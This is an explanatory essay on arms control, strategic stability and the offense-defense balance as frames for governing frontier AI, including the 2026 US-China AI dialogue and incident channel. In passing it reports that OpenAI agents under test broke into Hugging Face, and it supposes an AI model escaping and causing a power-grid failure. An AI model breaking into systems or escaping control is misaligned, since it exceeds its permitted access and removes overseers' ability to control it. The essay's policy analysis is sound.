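# Arms control, strategic stability and the offense-defense balance as models for governing frontier AI

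## What do arms control, strategic stability and the offense-defense balance mean?

Arms control means that potential enemies agree to limit the kinds, numbers or uses of their military capabilities. The idea took its modern form around 1960, in response to nuclear weapons. Some governments, companies and security scholars now apply its vocabulary to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether the vocabulary fits depends on whether a frontier model is a product, which has to be safe for its users and the people around them, or a capability that changes relations between rivals, as a new missile or fleet does.

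The leading AI developers' safety policies take the product view. Developers assess each model for the harm it might do, much as carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run trials. A developer names in advance the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. It sets a threshold for each capability and tests whether new models reach it. A model that does gets additional safeguards, including filters that block certain requests, limits on who has access, and tighter security to prevent theft of the trained parameters. If the safeguards fall short, the developer should hold the model back. These safeguards restrict customers but not the developer or the state whose laws it obeys, so a model that is safe to sell may still frighten a rival government that has nothing to match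 it.

### Restraint between enemies

In the 1950s, most people who wrote about weapons treaties meant disarmament, which they saw as the opposite of military policy. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling instead proposed "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or to reduce its scope and violence. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and Morton Halperin, added a third aim, to make preparing for war cheaper. None of these aims requires either side to own fewer weapons. An agreement under which both sides build better-protected missiles can count as arms control. A deep cut can make war more likely if the few weapons left are so easy to destroy that each side has reason to use its own first.

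The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), reduced this programme to two postulates: hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy itself, and arms control is therefore part of sound security policy. Both assume that armed forces exist to avoid a war that both sides would lose, which gives each side a stake in how the other arranges its forces. If their purpose were to win, anything that weakened the enemy would help, and there would be little to negotiate. The argument implies that the United States was better off when Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, though Jervis observes that early arms controllers rarely said so.

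The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1976 that arms control should concentrate on one of these aims, saving money. He thought it could do little for the other two, because a Soviet-American war was very unlikely and nobody could limit its destruction if it came. Jervis had some sympathy with this view, but added that arms control might have helped produce the stability that Brodie took for granted.

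### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build more or better arms in peacetime (arms-race stability).

Schelling called the danger in a crisis "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful state may attack when it thinks war is probable, because it expects to be attacked first if it waits. Its rival sees the preparations and reasons the same way, so each side's precautions confirm the other's fear.

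For example, suppose a state values continued peace at 0, a war it starts at −50, and a war its rival starts at −100. If the state waits, the rival attacks with probability *p*, so waiting has an expected value of −100*p*. Striking first is better when *p* is above 50 percent. Now suppose both sides put their missiles in hardened silos, so that a surprise attack achieves little and the value of starting a war falls to −90. Striking first is then better only when *p* is above 90 percent.

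Jervis complained that the standard analysis looked at the gap between the two war figures but neglected the value of peace. Suppose the figures are again −50 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, but the state expects its position to decay so badly that peace is worth only −40 to it. It should now strike if it thinks the chance of attack is above one in six, even though no weapon has changed. Jervis concluded that arms control has limited reach, because conflicts of political interest cause most wars. It is hard to find a single war that was inadvertent in the sense that both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to return to the status quo.

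Too much crisis stability may even be harmful. Jervis argued that some remaining danger keeps leaders cautious, and that if they came to believe no confrontation could get out of hand, they would feel freer to provoke one.

### The security dilemma

Arms-race stability raises the question of why states that want only to be safe would race at all. The usual answer is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make others less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and much of the later literature starts from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

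Within a country, people can protect themselves without alarming their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. States can seldom do the same. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that the fleet could only be meant for use against Britain. Jervis judged that the British were half right but overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German trade and colonies were at the mercy of the British navy.

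The problem remains even when states mean well, and Jervis used a story of Rousseau's to show why. Hunters who cooperate will trap a stag, which each of them prefers to a rabbit. But if one hunter runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each will stay in place only if they trust the rest to stay. For states, mutual restraint is like the stag, and the worst outcome is to have disarmed while the rival armed. The harm from that outcome is the main cause of the dilemma. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait and see what the rival does, while a more fragile one must react to the first ambiguous sign. Conditions are therefore best for an arms agreement when cheating does little immediate harm but a breakdown of cooperation would hurt everyone in the long run.

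According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two further variables. One is the offense-defense balance, or how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully rather than defend. The other is distinguishability, or whether an observer can tell capabilities for attack from capabilities for defense.

The offense-defense balance involves two questions, one for each kind of stability. For crisis stability, the question is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike or to absorb the other side's attack. For arms race stability, it is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose the answer is 50 cents, and each side responds to the other's purchases at that rate. A $100 million purchase then draws a response of $50 million, which draws one of $25 million, and total spending approaches $200 million. If each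 side instead needs $1.20 to offset a dollar, the purchases go from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keep growing.

Geography and technology have the most influence on the offense-defense balance. Seas, mountains and buffer zones slow an attacker down. Russia gave its railroads a broader gauge than its neighbors', which complicated supply both for armies invading Russia and for Russian armies invading its neighbors. Diplomacy can have a similar effect. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan's fleet too small to win far from home and the American fleet without strong bases from which to attack Japan, so both countries were safer for some years.

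Distinguishability is harder to define. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, a veteran of the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis granted that no simple definition exists but kept the distinction. A purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land, and fixed guns and fortifications come close to this. Most delegations at the interwar talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery were especially useful to a state planning an attack. Many weapons fall in between. Anti-aircraft missiles work only against an enemy that comes within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. With nuclear weapons, the labels can even be reversed, because a state that can shield its cities is freer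 to attack.

When offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, a government that arms only for defense can show that it is doing so, and one that plans aggression gives warning by the weapons it buys. A treaty also has an obvious subject, the weapons useful for attacking.

### Jervis's four worlds

Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds. The predictions are about states that are content with the existing division of territory and power, which Jervis called status-quo states.

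| Who has the advantage? | Can observers tell offense from defense? | Arms racing | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense | No ("doubly dangerous") | Likely; peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors | Extremely hard; incentives to strike first turn crises into wars |
| Defense | No | Avoidable; states can react slowly and keep fewer arms than a rival | Quite likely, if the states are of similar power and do not demand total security |
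| Offense | Yes | Avoidable if the offensive advantage is modest; defensive forces alarm nobody | Possible, but aggression may pay, and states must watch each other closely |
| Defense | Yes ("doubly stable") | No reason for it | Easy; aggressors reveal themselves by their forces |

Jervis thought most of history belongs in the second row: attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies and mobile guns that support a fortress can also support an invasion. Europe before 1914 resembled the first row. Leaders expected the next war to be short and the attacker to win it, so they armed in haste, and once war seemed likely each side felt strong pressure to move first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis wrote that the decade would have been doubly stable had anyone understood this. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in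 the same article, where he wrote that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. If so, Europe belonged in the second row, which would still have been a great improvement on the first.

The years between the world wars give less reason to hope that a strong defense will bring peace. Britain and France expected the defense to keep its advantage, and they adopted a relaxed and unthreatening posture. That would have worked with a Germany content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany wanted to change them and devoted its money and attention to finding a way around the defensive stalemate.

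The formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also casts doubt on the assumption that every shift toward offense makes states worse off. In the model, two states choose their levels of arms and decide whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, as in Jervis's scheme, because attack is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. But as the advantage shifts toward offense, their welfare falls and then rises in a U shape, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. A policy that moved them from extreme offensive advantage partway toward defense could therefore leave both worse off.

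### The balance as a cost ratio

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) makes "advantage" precise by defining it as a ratio: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on defending its border, and its neighbor would need forces worth $30 billion to break through. The ratio is 3. If cheap drones then let the neighbor break through for $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5. Defending still costs less than attacking, but a neighbor with $20 billion to spend can now afford to invade.

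The winner depends on budgets as well as the ratio. Even at a ratio of 3, a neighbor with four times the defender's money can afford to invade.

Drones might equally push the figure up. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda examined Taiwan's drones using four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment. They argue that drones can strengthen the island's defense by increasing attrition and complicating logistics, provided that Taiwan buys them at a sensible price, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine. So the claim that drones favor the defense is incomplete without details of whose drones they are, whom they are used against and for what purpose. The balance may also depend on the scale of investment. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks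 on software, and finds that growing investment favors the offense at low levels of spending and the defense at high levels.

### The dispute over the concept

Scholars have argued for decades over whether the offense-defense balance describes something real. Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the concept was too vague to support a theory, since writers used the same phrase for the ease of conquest and the incentive to strike first, among other things. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) surveys the theory sympathetically but lists many criticisms: that weapons do not divide into offensive and defensive, that states misperceive the balance, that other causes matter more, and that the balance always favors the defense.

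Broad and narrow definitions of the offense-defense balance both have problems. Stephen Van Evera included technology, doctrine, geography, domestic factors and diplomacy, in effect everything that affects how feasible conquest is. Critics replied that nobody could measure such a mixture, and that its main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, was nearly true by definition. A definition based on technology alone is easier to test but may explain much less. Critics also said that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio mixed up the balance with power and skill.

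Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the narrow, technological version against four developments since 1850: railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Theorists expect gains in mobility to favor the offense and gains in firepower to favor the defense. Lieber concluded that technology does occasionally favor one or the other, but that perceptions of a technological balance have had little effect on the likelihood of war. Damon Coletta, reviewing Lieber's later book *War and the Engineers* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, writes that across the cases, politics determined what the technology was used for. Armies used new mobility for defense as well as offense, and they found ways to overcome new firepower.

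This conflicts with Jervis's reading of 1914, in which a mistaken belief in the offense was a major cause of the war. That case is less secure than its fame suggests, and Jervis later called the history "quite ambiguous". Lieber's test also has a weakness, because it separates equipment from doctrine and assumes that powerful armies quickly learn the best use of what they have. Coletta cites a detailed history of the German army's long reorganization and experiments between the wars, and argues that Lieber's account makes the blitzkrieg of 1940 appear too suddenly. If armies learn at different speeds, a new technology can open a dangerous gap between them for some years even though it favors neither side in the end. Coletta adds that the balance of power, Lieber's preferred explanation, is no easier to measure, since it too depends on skill, geography and domestic unity.

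Defenders of the theory have accepted some criticisms and rejected others. Lynn-Jones argues that the theory never needed to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, because one can ask how hard conquest is whatever weapons the two sides choose. The objection that defense always has the advantage doesn't undermine the theory either, if what matters is the size of the advantage. In the border example, the fall from 3 to 1.5 changed the neighbor's options even though defense stayed cheaper throughout. Lynn-Jones concedes more about definitions, and advises scholars to stop looking for "the" offense-defense balance and accept that they have several theories, some about the whole international system and some about particular pairs of states.

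Lynn-Jones compares measuring the offense-defense balance to measuring inflation. No price index captures inflation exactly, yet governments publish one and central banks act on it, because even an arbitrary measure shows a trend if it is applied every year. To measure the balance, the US Army could stage an annual exercise at its training center in the California desert. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons and troops at current prices. The attacking commander would get more money in each round until the attackers won 70 or 90 percent of the time, and the amount they needed would be that year's measurement. Lynn-Jones acknowledges that it would be difficult to work out a figure for past eras, and that no exercise could show what the leaders of 1914 believed the figure to be.

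## Who wants to treat frontier AI as an arms-control problem, and what have states agreed?

Interest in arms control for AI has grown while nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. A few months later, the members of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, met to review it and could not agree on a final document. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force but has no effective means of verification.

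Scholars, research institutes and some companies have proposed restraints on AI. Governments have agreed to much less. The United States and China have promised to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. Neither has accepted a limit on the models it builds or on the compute (processing power) used to train them.

### Restraint before the weapon exists

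Shaw and colleagues propose anticipatory arms control, which means trying to secure restraint before armed forces adopt a technology or it becomes hard to restrict for some other reason. Older treaties dealt with things that states could define and monitor, such as missiles and bombers. Shaw and colleagues argue that AI fits that pattern badly because its main effects on security may come through the systems it changes, and nobody can count or ban those effects as objects.

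Shaw and colleagues give several reasons to act quickly. Private laboratories develop the capabilities, often before regulators understand them, and both markets and military rivalry reward speed. Military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart, which is Jervis's problem of distinguishability again. On this point they draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found restraint harder to achieve when, as with AI, the two uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

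They focus on dangers that lie between two more familiar ones, human extinction and the "bomb in a cave", their name for the fear that terrorists could use AI to skip the hard parts of building a weapon. They worry more about a technically advanced state that is stuck on one step of a nuclear program and uses AI to get past it. A state that already has nuclear weapons might use AI to design better warheads. AI in a command system might convince leaders they had a brief chance to gain an advantage, which would bring back the pressure to strike first that worried Schelling.

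To start work on this, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, gathered more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and the AI industry on April 8 and 9, 2026. They met at Asilomar, the conference grounds where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The organizers later released seven principles, which in shortened form are:

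1. AI must protect human survival.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. The governance of AI must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to govern risks in advance.
5. Monitoring and verification that use AI must be responsible and ethical.
6. The whole world must have a part in governing AI.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological facilities, or attacks on them.

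The second and seventh principles come closest to prohibitions that a state could keep or break. The others describe aims, and the thresholds that would turn them into rules do not exist yet. Shaw and colleagues write that it is time to develop those thresholds. Several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed continuing the process, though the article does not name them. The center plans a second conference for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

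The 1975 precedent is only partly encouraging. The biologists at that meeting ran the experiments themselves and could choose to stop. AI developers can also restrain themselves to some extent. The day before the 2026 conference opened, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. But Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies have often stopped short of restricting models with commercial value. They want a standing forum where developers and weapons experts decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits. Developers may notice a capability first, but they often lack the knowledge to judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

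Such a forum would be useful, but it would not be arms control in the usual sense, because laboratories and weapons experts are not potential enemies and an American company's promise does not bind a Chinese company. The forum could prepare the definitions that a later agreement between states would need. It may also come late for some military uses, since armies have already used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East.

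### Other users of the model

Anthropic has gone further than the Asilomar principles and called for a slowdown that rivals could verify, which would be arms control in the strict sense. Most other proposals are more modest and concern communication. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has a center for strategic stability that studies AI in nuclear command systems and works on a communications network meant to survive a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, three of the institute's staff, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), recommend regular contact between the two governments before an emergency, so that officials do not meet for the first time during one.

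Regular contact requires people who can act on what they hear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls for agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response, and warns that support from the two leaders alone "produces a channel rather than a process".

Some Chinese specialists want much the same. According to *China, US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier at Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the Chinese and US governments to resume official talks.

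### The first talks, 2023 to 2024

Those earlier talks began with a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts should meet to discuss advanced AI. They met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes the discussion as "candid and constructive".

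The two sides seem to have come for different purposes. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Washington treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been.

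The leaders themselves produced a more definite result in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out a specific use of AI, which few other statements between the two countries do. They gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. They also did not define human control. A president with four minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation is in control in one sense, but may have no practical way to question it.

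### The September 2026 agreement

Official talks resumed under President Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days after the visit, China announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Malay Mail, 2026).

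This is closer to nonproliferation than to arms control between equals. Two states that have a dangerous capability would cooperate to keep it from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they promoted the Nonproliferation Treaty. They clearly share an interest in doing so, but open-weight models are an obstacle because anyone can download and run them, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Brookings lists the treatment of open models among the issues the dialogue has yet to settle.

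By early September, the US and China were preparing for AI talks in the middle of the month. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes them as the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

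Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes both items in nearly the same words, but it refers to artificial intelligence instead of super intelligence and puts the next exchange in November. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

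The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese state media have kept the old term for Xi's own remarks. The difference is probably harmless, but it shows how loosely the two sides have drafted. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

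In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing cites the break-in as a reason for the two countries to keep talking. However, an official could not tell from the September texts whether such an event calls for a message. The break-in involved a serious loss of control, but the target was not a government, and nobody had attacked China.

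### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that the next summit would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. In his own account, reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented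 summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he did not name any.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a CNBC interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign. Later in the interview Bessent used the narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi's reported remark about human control is broader than either and does not mention armed forces. Until the governments publish a common text, it is safer to treat Bessent's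 account as an American description of an understanding than as an agreed rule.

The same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it contains nothing about AI. The three leaders announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

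It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. The talks were still pending on November 17, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither a session nor a working channel. The leaders did discuss AI there, so the governments may count the summit itself as the promised exchange. There is no public sign that either side has used the channel.

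### What each government wants

China has presented itself as a supporter of international rules. Its 2021 position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation, lost trust and escalating conflict, in language similar to that of Western arms controllers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). After Trump's May visit, China's foreign ministry said that the two leading AI powers should work together to improve AI governance for the benefit of all countries.

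These positions also suit China's interests. Rules made in a body with many members would give Beijing more influence than a race in which the United States leads. China is also behind in nuclear weapons, and it rejects three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A state that is catching up can consistently welcome rules on conduct while refusing numerical limits that might keep it behind. China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, so its support for governance does not mean that it intends to slow down. The Tsinghua commentary complains that Beijing has not set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape much of it.

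Xi and arms controllers use "strategic stability" to mean different things. Xi speaks of building a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the official account of Shenzhen places trade, drug enforcement and Taiwan under that heading. He means a relationship without unpleasant surprises. Arms controllers use the term to describe states' incentives to strike first or build more weapons. Two leaders could therefore endorse strategic stability together with quite different commitments in mind.

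The American government accepts talks with China but opposes global rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. The gap was already visible that summer, when the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counts that event among several competing gatherings.

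The case for the American position is that a lead in AI protects the United States and its allies. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which attackers are already using in cyber operations. On this view, a common limit would give up that lead. In September Trump gave the same reason for his reluctance to add guardrails.

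Chip export limits follow from this policy. Bessent said in November that the most advanced AI chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. That week the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where companies can rent computing power without importing chips. Such controls may slow China's progress, but they are not arms control, because China has agreed to nothing and the United States limits only what it sells. Chinese commentators expect the controls to push the country's firms toward self-sufficiency. If that happens, Washington would lose some of its leverage in any later bargain over compute.

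The United States is trying to deny China the means of building frontier AI while asking it to be candid when its models go wrong, and these two policies conflict. Bessent says that keeping humans in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of a promise that takes no advantage away from either side. It is less likely to be true of exchanges about testing methods, since a good test of a model also shows what the model can do. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders met warmly in Shenzhen but left their disputes over chips unresolved.

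### Confidence-building or arms control?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Lonergan (2026) argues that the September steps are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, to make accidental war less likely. The steps don't amount to arms control, in Lonergan's view, because the dialogue and channel would not restrain either side's innovation or change the balance of AI power between them, and they come with no verification or enforcement.

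The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow offers a model for reducing the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The two governments set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft heading toward the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship, which gave them less reason to misread the flights.

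Schelling and Halperin would have called this arms control, since their definition covered any military cooperation between enemies that makes war less likely. Crisis stability shows why the definition is so broad. In the earlier example, a state did better to strike first if it put the chance of being attacked above 50 percent. Hardened silos raise that threshold, and a hotline can reduce the risk of war too, by lowering the state's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked.

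Suppose a power grid fails, and officials put the chance that a rival is about to attack at 60 percent. The rival then sends a message that one of its AI models escaped and caused the failure. An innocent rival would send that message nine times in ten. If an attacker would send it only one time in ten, the estimate drops to about 14 percent and the case for striking first disappears. But an attacker has good reason to send the message too. If it would do so six times in ten, the estimate falls only to 50 percent, which is right at the threshold for striking first. The message is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless it comes with something an attacker would find hard to fake, such as records of what the model did. A channel for AI incidents would work best with some of the verification that Lonergan finds missing.

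Even under the broad definition, the September channel only partly qualifies as arms control. The definition requires cooperation that is military or at least bears on war, and the Treasury Department led the American side of these talks. Warning each other about criminals who had stolen a model would be sensible police work between rivals, while a warning that an escaped model had entered a military network would be arms control as Schelling and Halperin understood it. Neither government has defined an incident, so the channel could turn out to be either.

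Lonergan's distinction is harder to apply to the statements on human control. Even in the narrower sense of agreed restraint, arms control includes limits on use, such as a promise to keep machines from deciding on nuclear war. Nobody can verify that promise, but the Biological Weapons Convention also lacks effective verification, and few people would deny that it is arms control.

| Step | What it asks of the two states | Does it restrain a capability or use? | How could a rival check? |
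|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of November 2024 | Keep human control over nuclear use | Yes, one use | No agreed means |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | No | Not applicable |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warn each other of undefined incidents | No | No agreed means |
| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Keep humans in major military actions, or perhaps in all military decisions | Yes, if a common text confirms it | No agreed means |

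Lonergan's judgment on the dialogue and the channel predates the Shenzhen meeting but still holds. The 2024 statement is better described as a very small piece of arms control, a political promise about one use of AI that both states probably meant to avoid anyway. The label affects what one should expect. A hotline succeeds if a leader believes a true message in a crisis, even if both countries keep building larger models. Making those models smaller, slower to arrive or less widely available would require a kind of agreement that neither government has yet offered the other.

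## How could one measure whether AI favors attackers or defenders?

A government that wanted to limit only the AI models that help attackers more than defenders would need a way to identify them. Researchers can test whether a model "favors attackers" only if they specify the attacker, the defender, the attacker's goal, the costs to each side, the time period, and what would have happened without the model.

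One could test the claim that, over the next year, a new AI model will let a criminal gang with $50,000 shut down more small hospitals than it could have with the open-weight models already available, if the hospitals spend no more on security than they do now. This claim doesn't cover large banks, which might use the same model to find and repair their own security flaws before the gang attacks.

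Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender, and asked how AI would affect each. Lohn concluded that the field has too many aspects for a single answer. One difficulty is that people use "balance" to mean the relative cost of attack and defense, the damage attacks do, the leverage gained by threatening an attack, or the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. These can move in opposite directions. For example, a small state might gain influence by threatening a rich country's networks while actual attacks become rarer. Lohn also notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million, so a cost ratio means little unless one specifies the operation.

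### When both sides invest more

Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio for taking territory can change with the amount the two sides spend, even if their weapons stay the same, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. If $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, $6 million is not necessarily just enough to overcome $2 million. For example, if a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an attacker can walk around it. Twice the money covers the whole border, so the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, so Germany's invasion in 1940 might have gone worse if both countries had spent twice as much.

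To make the offense-defense balance precise, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by attacker and defender. One can then ask how much the attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a chosen level of success, or how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of investment. Either answer may change as both sides invest more.

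Their model of an invasion illustrates the mechanism with a border that has ten possible points of attack. At most one unit of force fits at each point, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its force.

When two equal armies grow at the same rate, the growth can first help the attacker exploit gaps in the defense and then help the defender close them. If each side has one unit of force, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker masses its whole army at one point, loses 0.2 units breaking through, and gets 0.8 across. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get across, and with four the figure falls to 0.8. With five, nothing gets across, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker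 cannot fit enough force at any of them to beat it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of a point defeats an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but success at even one point matters.

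Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles, and the defender fires one interceptor at each, with an even chance of hitting. Five missiles get through. With a hundred on each side, fifty get through. Interceptors would get in each other's way before they formed a solid wall around a ship, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. The outcome is less clear for drones. Defending drones could hover, coordinate, and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace around the target it protects.

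New technology can also create a new form of conflict or change what a given force can do. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought analysts had neglected how it changes the quantity of forces, which matters for AI because software is easy to copy. An AI system that searches code for flaws has an effect like that of attackers and defenders both suddenly hiring many more researchers.

### An example with 100 flaws

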